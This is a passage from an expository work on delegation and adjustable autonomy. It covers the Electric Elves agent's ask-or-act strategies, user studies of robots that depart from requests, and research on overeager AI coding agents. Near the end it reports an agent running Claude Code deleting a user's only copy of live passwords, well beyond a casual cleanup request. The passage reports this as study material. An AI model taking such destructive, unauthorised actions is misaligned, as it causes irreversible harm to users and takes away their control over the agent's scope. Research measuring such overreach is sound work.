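The first two rows represent the old choice between asking and acting. Longer strategies let an agent consult people who would otherwise be too risky to rely on. Anna may be the best judge of when she will arrive but very bad at answering her phone, so it is too risky for Ben to ask her unless he can take back control of the decision.

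Planning the whole sequence matters because the value of each step depends on the later ones. An agent that decides each step separately could ask, postpone and ask again many times when one longer postponement would have been less disruptive.

### How long to wait

Four elements determine the value of a strategy:

- Decision quality, *Q*, is the expected value of a decision by a particular person or agent. It takes account of how likely they are to make a mistake and how much the mistake would cost.
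- Response probability, *P*(*t*), describes how likely the person is to answer at each moment.
- Waiting cost, *W*(*t*), is what the team has lost by time *t* because nobody has decided. It never falls, and it stops growing at some deadline.
- A schedule change has a size, *v*, which is how far it moves the clock back, and a price, *c*.

For "ask, then act at time *T*", the expected value is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) · [*Q*ₕ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) · [*Q*ₐ(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

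*Q*ₕ is the quality of the human's decision, *Q*ₐ is the quality of the agent's, and *S*(*T*) is the integral of *P*(*t*) from *T* to infinity, which is the probability that no answer has come by time *T*. The integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time, multiplying the probability of an answer at each moment by the answer's value minus the waiting cost. The last term covers the cases in which the agent has to decide.

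The best *T* has a simple form if both qualities are constant and the human answers at a constant rate *r*. When Ben waits a moment longer, he has a small chance, proportional to *r*, of getting Anna's better decision instead of his own, and the team pays for the extra moment. He should therefore keep waiting until the marginal cost of waiting catches up with the expected gain:

*W*′(*T*) = *r* · (*Q*ₕ − *Q*ₐ)

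(Differentiating the expected value with respect to *T* and setting the result to zero gives the same condition.)

For example, suppose Anna's decision is worth 10 points more than Ben's and she answers at a rate of 0.1 per minute, or after ten minutes on average. Waiting loses 0.1 points per minute at first, and this loss grows exponentially, as 0.1 · exp(0.2*t*), because people get more annoyed the longer they wait. The right-hand side is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The loss per minute reaches 1 when exp(0.2*t*) = 10, so *T* is about 11.5 minutes.

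| Ben takes the decision back after | Chance that Anna has answered | Expected gain over deciding at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 39% | 3.3 |
| 11.5 minutes | 68% | 4.7 |
| 20 minutes | 86% | 2.3 |
| 30 minutes | 95% | −9.6 |

If Ben waits at most five minutes for an answer, he gives up nearly a third of the possible gain. If his limit is longer than about 23 minutes, he would do better not to ask at all. Anna will almost certainly have answered by then, but in the rare cases when she hasn't, the long wait does enough harm to outweigh the gains from all the other cases.

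Under the rule, Ben should also wait longer for someone who usually answers quickly. In Electric Elves, users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer and an hour to answer one on their handheld. With the other numbers unchanged, Ben should wait 15 minutes for Anna if she is in her office but about two and a half minutes if she has only her handheld.

This assumes that her answer is as likely in the next minute as it was in the last. Scerri and colleagues found this a reasonable approximation for people who move around a lot. But if Anna normally answers from her desk within five minutes and has been silent for twelve, she has probably left her desk. Ben should expect a slower answer and take the decision back earlier than the time the formula gives.

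### What a postponement is worth

Suppose Ben postpones the meeting at time Δ, and Anna answers later, at time *t*. The value of her decision is then:

*Q*ₕ − *W*(Δ) + *W*(Δ − *v*) − *W*(*t* − *v*) − *c*

The team cannot recover the *W*(Δ) it has already lost. After the postponement, losses build up again from an earlier point on the curve, Δ − *v*, and Ben also loses *c* for disrupting everyone's plans.

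In the example, suppose Ben reaches 11.5 minutes without an answer and postpones the meeting by 15 minutes. The team's loss from waiting falls from 1 point per minute to 0.05, and takes another 15 minutes to climb back to 1. Anna has a 78% chance of answering in that time. Compared with deciding on the spot, postponing gains the team about 6 points, before subtracting the penalty for moving the meeting. Ben should therefore postpone if that penalty is less than 6 points.

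If Anna still hasn't answered after the extra 15 minutes, Ben's situation is the same as before, so postponing again is at least as useful as it was the first time. If each delay did no more harm than the last, he would keep postponing until she answered. That policy is sensible if she answers at the expected rate, but terrible if she is asleep. Something similar happened with the meeting that moved almost 50 times. In practice, each delay annoys people more than the one before. The later version of Friday took this into account, and its designers ruled out a fourth delay.

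### When each strategy is best

Scerri and colleagues derive three general lemmas. One is that the agent should take a decision back from the human if, at some point, the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own. This becomes more likely when losses from waiting grow faster, when the human is less likely to answer, or when the agent decides nearly as well as the human.

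An agent should therefore sometimes wait indefinitely. Suppose Ben loses a steady 0.5 points per minute while he waits, and Anna still answers at a rate of 0.1 per minute. However long he has already waited, he can expect to wait another ten minutes and lose 5 points, which is less than the 10 he gains from her decision. He never has a reason to take the decision back, even if his total loss becomes very large. At a steady 2 points per minute, he should never have asked. A time limit is useful in this model because the loss per minute grows, so a wait that was worth starting may stop being worth continuing.

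By another lemma, a schedule change is worth including if it is expected to reduce the harm from waiting by more than the harm it causes. The reduction is greatest when the human has a moderate chance of answering soon. If Anna is about to answer, Ben gains little from extra time, and if she is unreachable, the postponement causes harm and he still gets no answer.

The remaining lemma is that, for any number of schedule changes, some combination of costs, qualities and response times makes that number optimal. Longer strategies are therefore not always better than shorter ones, even in a team.

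To see how often the best strategy involves more than one transfer of control, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, including an agent that could decide instantly but less well than anyone else. It did in 70% of cases. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best judge and leave it there. When it grew quickly, the best strategy was usually to give the best judge a brief chance and then let the agent decide. The best strategies varied most at intermediate rates, though they usually had fewer than eight steps. The 70% figure depends on how the researchers drew their random groups, so it doesn't measure how often real teams need such strategies.

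### Choosing a strategy as things change

A strategy such as HDA assumes that the probability of an answer stays the same, but users of Electric Elves moved between their offices, the meeting room and places outside the building. Scerri and colleagues therefore had Friday plan with a Markov decision process. In this standard method, a designer lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability of each outcome, and an algorithm calculates the best action for every state.

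For a meeting, the state included who had control, whether the user had answered, the time, the user's location, and the meeting's current status. Each meeting had 2,800 states, mainly because the researchers divided time so finely. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce that the user would or would not attend. The calculation rewarded Friday for getting the user's answer and for a meeting that went ahead with the user present. It penalised Friday for changing the schedule, keeping people waiting, and sending messages, and the penalty was higher for messaging a phone than for showing a box on the user's screen.

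In one resulting plan, Friday would ask the user, wait if she didn't answer, and postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if she was still in the wrong place shortly before it started. If she had set off in the meantime, Friday could have done something else.

Scerri and colleagues also used the simpler equations to calculate the value of each strategy for a user who stayed in one place:

| Situation | Act alone (A) | Ask, then act (HA) | Ask, postpone, then act (HDA) | What Friday's plan did |
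|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small meeting, active participant, away | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, passive participant, away | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |

Asking and waiting indefinitely was far worse in every case, with values from −277 down to negative numbers with 17 zeros, because the equations let the penalty for waiting grow exponentially. Asking with a limit on the wait nearly tripled the value of Friday's decision about a small meeting when the user was in her office. It added nothing for a large meeting that she was missing while in another building, because the other attendees would have had to wait too long.

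Friday's plans often began with postponements that the equations did not predict, but otherwise matched the best strategy in each row. This shows that the equations summarize the planner well, though both depend on the same people's estimates of how much harm a late meeting does.

The equations also saved some work. The decision about when to close an auction for a presenter hardly varied from week to week, so the researchers replaced its planner with three lines of code that followed the HA strategy. In three recorded auctions, the planner closed the bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining, and the new code would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% remaining.

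### Limits that users set

Users sometimes knew things that the designers' estimates left out, but few could have expressed this knowledge as probabilities. Scerri and colleagues let them forbid or require particular actions or states instead. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others could require it to ask them, rather than act alone, if they were in their office at the time of a meeting.

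Friday applied these limits before it compared the expected values of plans. It first ruled out any plan that might break a prohibition, then ranked the rest by how many requirements they met. If a user had forbidden lunchtime meetings, no benefit to the team could justify one. Friday also ruled out steps that might lead to a forbidden state, so it could not postpone a meeting if doing so might leave it in a situation where the user had forbidden every possible action.

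Scerri and colleagues proved that a plan without a warning would never break a prohibition if the planner's description of what can happen was correct. If a prohibition conflicted with a requirement, the prohibition took priority, and Friday could tell the user about the conflict.

Letting users set constraints gives them much of what they would want from an agreement about a delegate's initiative. Anna can tell Ben which meetings he may not change and let him use his judgement about the rest, without having to estimate how good he is at rescheduling. In a test, the researchers combined ten constraints from all the users. These eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and made planning 28% faster, but still left a great many possible plans. No single user was willing or able to supply ten constraints.

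### Seven months in an office

Ten people in the research group used the new version of Electric Elves heavily from June to December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed, including regular meetings cancelled because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own, and users made the rest. In five of seven auctions, the agents chose the presenter without human help. People chose the presenter in the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a visitor to the group.

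The new version never repeated the serious mistakes of the old one. Most of its errors were small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent very few emails about late meetings, and they ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local Subway restaurant talked about marketing to computers.

The system had disadvantages too. Users felt they had less privacy because it posted their locations on a web page. Some began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not decide they were late and delay the meeting. This may have been good for punctuality, but it also means that people and the agent were adjusting to each other. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring et al., 2008), a later account, counts privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons, alongside adjustable autonomy.

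The old mistakes did not recur, which is fairly good evidence for the new method because the system ran all day for months and had many chances to repeat them. But there was no comparison group, the designers were among the users, and they changed several things at once. The new version planned ahead, factored in inconvenience to others, and could postpone a meeting while waiting for an answer. A simple limit on the number of delays might have been enough to prevent the 50 postponements.

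### When schedule changes are very cheap or very dear

As Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for changing the schedule, the number of states in which Friday would ask its user rose at first and then fell, so the agent did not always ask more often as the consequences of its decision became more serious.

Friday asks its user most often when moving a meeting would be moderately disruptive, because the right decision then depends on whether the user is really going to be late. If moving the meeting would cause almost no disruption, Friday can move it without asking, because a mistake does little harm. If moving it would be extremely disruptive, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't, so it has little reason to ask. As postponements became more disruptive, Friday also announced more often that its user would not attend.

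Varying the penalty for keeping people waiting produced the same pattern for a different reason. When the penalty was low, Friday decided well enough by itself. When it was very high, waiting for an answer would have done too much harm, so Friday acted alone even though it was likely to decide badly. An agent may therefore act alone because it is confident or because it has run out of time, and the two cases call for different remedies.

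These results count states in a calculated plan, not what happened in the office, where some states are much more common than others. Small changes to the settings the researchers used made little difference to the plan. At other settings, a small change could alter it dramatically, especially a change in how much a meeting was worth without the user.

### One human, many questions

The 2002 model deals with one decision at a time and assumes that the human's answer is correct. Later researchers questioned both simplifications.

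In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) noted that human advice had sometimes made a team perform worse in simulations of disaster response. The human could see the overall situation but could not keep up with what each agent was seeing. They concluded that a team can neither blindly accept nor blindly reject human input. In the equations, this means that *Q*ₕ is sometimes lower than *Q*ₐ, and the agent then has no reason to transfer control.

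Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, applied transfer-of-control strategies to a group of many drones and a few people. A separate mobile agent carried each decision around the group and either got human input or made the decision itself.

When many agents need the same person, each question delays the answers to the others. The 2002 article named this as a problem for future work, and it has become more common now that one person can run several AI agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the problem. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search existing records for it, ask the human, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

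They prove that the questions cannot be ranked correctly by looking at each task separately. In their example, task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer probably isn't there. If these are the only two tasks, the human should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because the agent on task A can search the records in the meantime, and if it finds the answer, she is free for C.

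Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier. An agent with nothing else to do wastes time while it waits for an answer, so it may do better to search first, but one that can work during the wait loses less by asking at once. In one of their examples, the chance that the human has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added. A low number of questions therefore doesn't always mean that agents are using someone's time well.

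Their method calculates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other by sharing the human, and adds that delay to the penalty for each question. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average total penalty was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its penalty was 18–31% lower than those of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking.

They also tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol working on purchasing tasks, four at a time. When the human was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the method cost 11.2% less on average than planning for each agent separately. The saving varied widely across ten trials but was close to what the model predicted. When the human was always available and searches were expensive, the method saved nothing.

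The human in this experiment was a program that always gave the right answer. The model also leaves out acting on a best guess and postponing the deadline, two of the steps that mattered most in Electric Elves. Wang and colleagues suggest letting agents guess, at the risk of having to redo the work. Agents would then again have to decide when to stop waiting.

### What agent systems do now

Current guidance for AI agents mostly resembles the older rules, which decide only once whether to transfer control. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deciding whether to interrupt a human based on whether the action is reversible, how widely its effects spread, how confident the agent is, how much the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before. The list omits how long the human will take to answer and who will be kept waiting.

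Some systems do pass control more than once, but they use counts of failures instead of waiting costs. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent asks a human for help after failing more than three sub-tasks in a row. The researchers chose this limit by experiment, to balance completing more tasks against bothering people less. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, Claude looks for a safer alternative when the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the system stops and asks the developer. In Scerri and colleagues' notation, both systems follow AH.

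Engineers have put more work into making long waits harmless. *A2H* (2026) describes two ways for an agent to wait. The agent can stay active until a reply arrives, which suits urgent questions but uses computing resources, or save its work, shut down and resume when the human answers. *SemaClaw* (2026) keeps a session intact however long approval takes. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent receives an estimate of the wait and can do other tasks in the meantime.

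The 2002 model helps explain why this is often good enough. If waiting costs rise slowly, the best strategy is to hand over the decision and leave it there. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66% of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and that 15 of the 20 systems it examined in detail could run in the background. Some processed requests hourly or overnight. If nobody needs the result until the next day, a question left unanswered in the afternoon does little harm.

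More is at stake when other people depend on the result, and some users seem to allow for this themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four Claude Code sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each review before it is sent. He accepts the delay to protect his colleagues from bad decisions, whereas under the 2002 model, a shorter wait might be better.

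Systems also differ in what happens when the human does not answer. In H(5)A, the agent decides for itself after five minutes. In *Nexus* (2026), a question also expires after a set time, but expiry does not count as approval, so an action that needs consent cannot go ahead.

What an agent should do when its user doesn't reply depends on why it asked. Friday was allowed to decide whether to delay a meeting, and asked because its user knew more. An agent that asks before deleting a customer's files may have all the information it needs but lack permission. When Anna doesn't reply, Ben still has whatever authority he had before he asked, so he can act on his own guess about when she will arrive. He can't treat her silence as permission to cancel the meeting if she had reserved that decision for herself. *SemaClaw* separates requests for permission from requests for information, but handles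 both by pausing until the user responds. When the agent only lacks information and five people are sitting in a meeting room, pausing may be the worst option.

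## How people judge help that departs from their request

Anna could be pleased to reach Milan early and still be annoyed that Ben changed her train. Experiments suggest that people sometimes prefer the result when a robot departs from their request but are less satisfied with its choice to do so. The experiments that test Castelfranchi and Falcone's categories most directly took place in Rome, where Cantucci and Falcone developed their robot museum guide.

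### How the museum guide chooses a tour

The robot's program stores beliefs about the museum and about what people want, believe and plan. It also infers further goals from each visitor's profile. For example, it assumes that someone who likes Impressionism will probably enjoy other modern art more than ancient art.

In the version that Cantucci and Falcone tested in 2022, the robot also had a model of what the museum's curators wanted. Each artistic period had a high, medium or low relevance rating, based on how original its works were and how much they had influenced the history of art. The robot then looked for a compromise:

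1. If the visitor's favourite period had the top rating, it showed that period.
2. If not, it looked for a top-rated period in the same broad category, such as modern art.
3. If there was none, it tried a neighbouring category.
4. If that failed too, it chose at random from the periods the visitor had not ruled out.

A visitor therefore got literal help only if her taste matched the curators' ratings. Cantucci and Falcone argue that the curators' aims usually serve visitors too, because curators want to show visitors important works that are new to them. Still, the robot is mediating between two parties. If Ben chose Anna's train partly to suit the railway, she would want to know that before deciding how much he had helped her.

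### The pilot study

The 26 people in the pilot each took one virtual tour. The robot gave 11 of them the period they had chosen (literal help) and 15 a different one (critical help), without saying why. They then rated how satisfied they were with its recommendation, given their original choice. The average rating was 4.36 out of 5 for literal help and 3 for critical help.

Cantucci and Falcone point out that 73.3% of the people who received critical help judged it positively, but this figure includes four people who gave the middle rating. Of the 15 people, seven were satisfied or very satisfied and four were dissatisfied. If the average was exactly 3, at least three of those four must have given the lowest possible score. The average therefore hides a division between people who were happy with the substitute and a few who strongly disliked it.

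The robot assigned help by its rules, not at random, so everyone who got literal help had chosen a period that the curators rated highly. Some of the gap between the two groups may reflect these visitors' existing tastes or the quality of the works they saw.

### Two tours for each visitor

*Redefining User Expectations* avoided this problem by giving every participant both kinds of help. The 84 participants were visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni, an exhibition centre in Rome, who met the robot after seeing the exhibitions. The robot asked about their tastes and how crowded a room they would tolerate.

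Each visitor then took two virtual tours, one literal and one critical, drawn from a collection of 344 artworks. To imitate a crowded museum, the program could obscure parts of a picture or play background noise over the robot's descriptions. The literal tour contained the most important works from the period the visitor had named. The critical tour could include important works from other periods, and it accounted for crowding and the periods the visitor disliked. Some visitors took the literal tour first, and others took the critical tour first.

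| Average rating | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the tour (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| The robot's choice, compared with the visitor's stated tastes (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise at the robot's choices (−5 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.49 |

Visitors preferred the critical tour but were less satisfied with the robot's choice. Both differences are modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had expected critical help to score higher on all three measures.

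For the second row, visitors compared the robot's choice with the "artistic habits" they had described. The researchers treat their answers as a measure of satisfaction with the robot's behaviour. They suggest that help beyond the request can lead to misunderstandings and doubts, and that visitors may not want a robot to act as their tutor. But a tour made up entirely of someone's favourite period is almost certain to score well on this comparison. A visitor could give the critical tour a lower mark because it matched her stated taste less closely, without thinking that the robot had done anything wrong. The researchers would have had to ask visitors directly to learn whether they thought the robot had overstepped.

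### The order of the tours

The advantage of the critical tour depended on the order of the tours. Visitors who took it first rated it significantly higher than the literal tour that followed. Those who took the literal tour first did not rate the two significantly differently. Yet the researchers write in their discussion that the finding was "independent of the order" in which visitors received the two kinds of help. *Effects of Robot’s Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, a later account of the same experiment by Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, repeats this claim. The claim is true for satisfaction with the robot's choice, which was lower for critical help in either order, but not for satisfaction with the tour.

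One possible explanation is that visitors were fresher on the first tour and enjoyed it more, whichever kind it was. This would add to the advantage of critical help when the critical tour came first and cancel that advantage when it came second. In that case, the average over both orders would still be a fair estimate of how much better the critical tour was.

Alternatively, the first tour may have changed how visitors saw the second. After a tour of masterpieces from several periods, a tour of one period might seem narrow, whereas someone who began with her favourite period might not miss the variety. Part of the advantage would then come from the comparison, and visitors who took only one tour would not have noticed it. Comparing only the first tours would help separate the two explanations. It would also be closer to ordinary delegation, in which Anna makes the journey only once.

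### Whether the tours were critical help

In the pilot, replacing the requested period was critical help only if the visitor's aim was an enjoyable visit. "Critical help" doesn't quite fit the larger study either, because a tour that mixed in other periods achieved only part of what the visitor had asked for. "Critical sub-help" seems a better description.

The researchers might answer that the robot was serving needs the visitor had not expressed, which would bring the tour closer to hyper-critical help. This is plausible for the famous works from other periods, but less so for crowding, because the robot had asked about that and the visitor had answered. Someone who has just said that she dislikes crowded rooms would reasonably expect a guide to use that information, and the literal tour did not use it.

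The experiment therefore compared a robot that acted on one stated preference with a robot that balanced several preferences and added a guess. This helps us understand how people react when a guide doesn't give them quite what they asked for, but it is less relevant to cases like the cancelled train, where Ben changes the means and Anna gets everything she wanted.

### A robot that takes the next step unasked

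*The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, 2025) reports an online experiment on over-help with 373 Italian speakers. Each participant chose a tower of four coloured pieces, told a Nao robot which piece to move, and then watched a video of the robot moving it. The literal robot moved only that piece, while the over-helping robot then moved the next one as well. The researchers also varied whether the robot completed the tower and whether it was agreeable or grudging. The agreeable robot gestured and said it was great to work together, while the grudging one stayed seated and complained of boredom.

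Participants' trust in the robot's abilities depended far more on whether it succeeded than on whether it over-helped. On a scale from 1 to 6, trust averaged 4.61 when the robot completed the tower and 2.96 when it failed. Over-help raised trust only when the robot succeeded, from 4.45 to 4.77. This increase occurred even though the over-helping robot made moves that nobody had requested and one of the measure's four items was how well the robot adhered to instructions.

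Participants also said how much of a new tower they would direct themselves. If an agreeable robot had succeeded, they would leave more of the work to one that had over-helped than to one that had waited for instructions (4.15 compared with 3.27 on a five-point scale). If it had failed, they would leave less to the one that had over-helped (2.16 compared with 3.03). With a grudging robot, over-help made no significant difference. (The questionnaire gave higher numbers to closer control, but Cantucci and colleagues interpret higher scores as more delegation, so they presumably reversed the scale.)

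The results for emotional trust, which covered qualities such as friendliness, are hard to use. Cantucci and colleagues write that over-help raised this trust in the grudging robot, but the averages they give for the two groups show less trust with over-help.

The experiment's conditions also favoured over-help. The screen showed a picture of the finished tower, so the goal was clear, and the robot's extra move was one the participant would soon have asked for anyway. When Ben books a taxi, by contrast, he has to guess whether Anna wants one. The comparison with the failing robot is perhaps more useful, because it suggests that people object more to initiative when they already have reason to doubt the helper's competence.

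In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2026), people met a robot called Pepper that was made to seem either more or less autonomous. Its apparent autonomy affected how sincere they thought it was but had no significant effect on other aspects of trust. This fits the tower experiment, in which initiative alone had no significant overall effect on trust.

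### Disobedience that gets a better result

*The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments in which participants chose a box for a robot avatar to collect. Each box was worth a certain number of points, so the benefit of disobedience was easier to measure than in a museum, where visitors can disagree about which tour is better.

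Some of the robots could disobey and collect a different box. One kind did so to get the participant a better result, and another did so without changing the result. If the requested result was the points from the chosen box, the first kind gave something closer to critical over-help, and the second gave critical help that gained nothing. The first two experiments also included a robot that always obeyed and one that acted at random.

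After the task, the researchers measured trust with a trust game. In a typical trust game, a player decides how much to give a partner, the amount grows, and the partner decides how much to return. Players who give more are showing more trust, so researchers can observe trust in a decision as well as ask about it.

Participants generally trusted the helpful robot more than the one that disobeyed for no benefit. The third and fourth experiments separated two kinds of benefit, avoiding a loss and gaining something extra. Participants still generally trusted the helpful robot more, but not when it was unreliable at avoiding losses. Anna might react the same way if Ben moved her off the 9:00 to protect her from a strike and the replacement was cancelled too, because he would have overruled her and she would still have missed the meeting.

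People's trust in one kind of helpful robot was also almost uncorrelated with their trust in the other. *Supplementary Materials S3*, which accompanies the study, reports correlations of 0.05 in the third experiment and −0.01 in the fourth. But people who felt in control with one of these robots usually felt in control with the other, with correlations above 0.8. The reported p-values suggest that each experiment had only about 40 participants, so the study could easily have missed weak correlations.

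### Control, trust and disagreement about the robot

Woźniak and colleagues conclude that people's trust in a robot was unrelated to how much control they felt they had. This holds for the helpful robots in all four experiments. But when a robot disobeyed without improving the result, people who felt more in control trusted it more in two of the four experiments (correlations of 0.46 and 0.36). Perhaps people mind losing control more when they get nothing in return, although two results out of four are weak evidence for this.

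The feeling of control also depended on which other robots people met. In the first two experiments, participants felt more in control with the robot that left the result unchanged than with the helpful one. In the last two, which had no obedient or random robot, they felt more in control with the helpful ones. Answers to a question such as "how much control did you have?" may therefore partly reflect what people are comparing the robot with.

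Participants were split on whether the helpful robot was cooperative. Their ratings fell into two clusters, as did their ratings of joint agency, the feeling that they and the robot were acting together. Apparently, some people saw the robot as a partner looking after their score, while others saw it as competing with them for control.

Some participants may have misread the rating scale, but that probably doesn't explain the whole division. In the first experiment, those who rated the helpful robot as more competitive tended to rate the random one as more cooperative (a correlation of −0.78), as one would expect if a few people had the scale backwards. But in the second and third experiments, people who thought a helpful robot was competitive also trusted it less in the trust game, which did not use that scale.

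### Assistance and the sense of agency

Sense of agency is the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied how it changes when a robot corrects its user's movements. Their 24 participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards an object. The computer combined their command with its own:

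movement = *α* × robot's command + (1 − *α*) × user's command

The user has complete control over the direction of movement when *α* is 0, and the computer does when *α* is 1. The arm moved only while the participant was using the joystick, and the participant largely determined its speed. The computer always steered straight for the right object, so it changed how the participant reached the goal but not the goal. This closely resembles critical help, repeated many times a second.

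More assistance produced shorter paths but a weaker sense of agency. Participants agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Across 120 movements, path length and sense of agency had a correlation of 0.52. Reducing the assistance both lengthened the path and gave participants more control over it, so the correlation doesn't mean that a longer path itself makes people feel in control. Some movements with a lot of assistance were close to the shortest path and still left the participant with a reasonable sense of agency.

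A weaker sense of agency did not lead most people to refuse assistance. When participants could set *α* with a dial, they chose close to full assistance in 20.3% of trials and none in 4.7%. In 53.6% of trials the average *α* was around 0.5, but the dial started there, so this may partly reflect reluctance to adjust it. Collier and colleagues had also told participants that speed did not matter, which removed one reason to want more help.

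In a follow-up to the box experiments described in *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, people remotely operated a real humanoid robot. More assistance made them more efficient, but they felt less responsible for the outcome. That could be a serious disadvantage in work where somebody has to answer for mistakes.

People may not mind a correction they can't detect. In Collier and colleagues' test, most participants failed to notice a difference of 0.1 in *α*, but more than half noticed 0.2. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes a pursuit game in which implicit guidance improved performance and strengthened perceived autonomy. But if a designer kept every correction too small to notice, the user would feel in control without having control, since she could hardly object to changes she didn't know about.

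### Judging the outcome and judging the helper

A better-liked museum tour did not make visitors happier with the robot's choice, but a better result in the box game generally made participants trust the robot more. This may be because participants in the game could see at once from their points whether the robot's choice was better, while a museum visitor had only her own impressions and could not tell why the guide had ignored her favourite period. Anna is usually in a position more like the visitor's. If Ben moves her to the 8:30 and she arrives on time, she may never find out what would have happened on the 9:00.

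Which kind of help seems better also depends on what researchers measure. A museum would choose critical help if it measured only how much visitors enjoyed their tours, but literal help if it measured only whether they felt the robot had respected their tastes. Neither measure shows whether visitors would use the robot again. The trust game and the question about directing a new tower come closer to measuring that, but trusting a robot with points is different from trusting it with a journey, and the question concerned an imaginary task.

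Averages are also a poor guide when people disagree as much as they did about the helpful box-collecting robot. If half of a delegate's users welcome its departures and half resent them, a policy that suits the average user may suit very few of them. The delegate would do better to find out whether its own user welcomes departures.

### Low stakes and first meetings

A disappointing virtual tour wastes a few minutes, and a badly chosen box loses some points. People might be much less forgiving if a helper's departure from their request made them miss a flight, but they might also be more grateful if it saved them from missing one. Higher stakes would therefore not necessarily make people prefer obedience.

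The museum visitors and the people building towers also judged the robot after a single session. They had no past dealings with it to teach them when it would take the initiative, so they had little basis for the kind of entitlement that develops between Anna and Ben. With more experience, they might become less surprised or more irritated.

Some longer-term evidence comes from assistive robotics. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks, either steering it themselves or letting it work automatically. Automatic operation took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end of the study was higher with manual control. At least in that case, having time to get used to automation did not make people prefer it.

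The lack of an explanation may matter even more. The pilot robot never gave a reason for changing the tour, and the robot in the larger museum study gave one only after the interaction. Cantucci and Falcone expect an explanation to make critical help more acceptable. This seems likely, because a visitor who asks for Cubism and gets Neoclassicism with no explanation can't tell whether the robot is helping her or has malfunctioned. Ben, by contrast, would normally mention the strike when he sent Anna the new ticket.

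The museum robots also never asked before they changed a tour. A robot could have offered to add a few masterpieces from other periods, and visitors who wanted only Impressionists could have declined. Those who accepted might have enjoyed the better tour without feeling that the robot had ignored their request.

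## Overeager actions by AI coding agents

AI coding agents are programs that use a language model to read files, run commands and edit code on a user's computer, often for long periods without supervision. An agent that departs from a request can cause lasting damage. In 2026, researchers began to measure how often these agents go beyond a harmless request. They call the extra steps overeager actions.

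### What counts as overeager

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define the term formally. Let *A* be the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and let *R* be a list of sensitive places, such as files that hold passwords. In slightly simplified notation, an action *op* is overeager if:

*op* ∉ *A*, and either writes(*op*) ≠ ∅ or reads(*op*) ∩ *R* ≠ ∅

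An action is overeager if it falls outside what the user authorised and either changes something or reads something sensitive. Reading an ordinary file without permission doesn't count, and neither does planning a deletion without carrying it out.

An agent that repairs a fault the user never mentioned is overeager, even if the user is delighted, unless the request implicitly covered the repair. Because a request can cover actions implicitly, *A* is hard to determine. Test designers can decide in advance what each request covers, but in ordinary use nobody has specified this.

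*ParanoiaEval* (2026) distinguishes overeagerness from two related faults. An agent with an "action bias" changes code that is already correct, and one that "overedits" rewrites more than a repair needs. Both can happen inside a file the user has told the agent to change, whereas overeagerness concerns whether the user permitted the action.

### The tidied folder

In Qu and colleagues' main example, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are junk, and two others, a project description and some notes, belong to the user's work. The fifth, `.env.old`, looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

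A cautious agent would delete the two junk files and ask about the other three, but Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five. Three of the four products that Qu and colleagues show handling this request destroyed the passwords.

The folder is now tidy, so the agent would pass a test that checked only whether the junk was gone. The file's name makes the mistake understandable, but opening the file would have taken only a moment. The agent deleted the only copy of the passwords, so nobody can recover them.

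### Stating the scope or leaving it out

Qu and colleagues generated 500 scenarios from 101 starting points, covering 24 kinds of overreach, such as deleting too much, collecting passwords and weakening security settings. They kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious run set off fewer of its "traps" than a scripted overeager one. They then tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands with six models, in about 7,500 runs. They judged each run by fixed rules, using a log of the agent's actions and snapshots of the files before and after.

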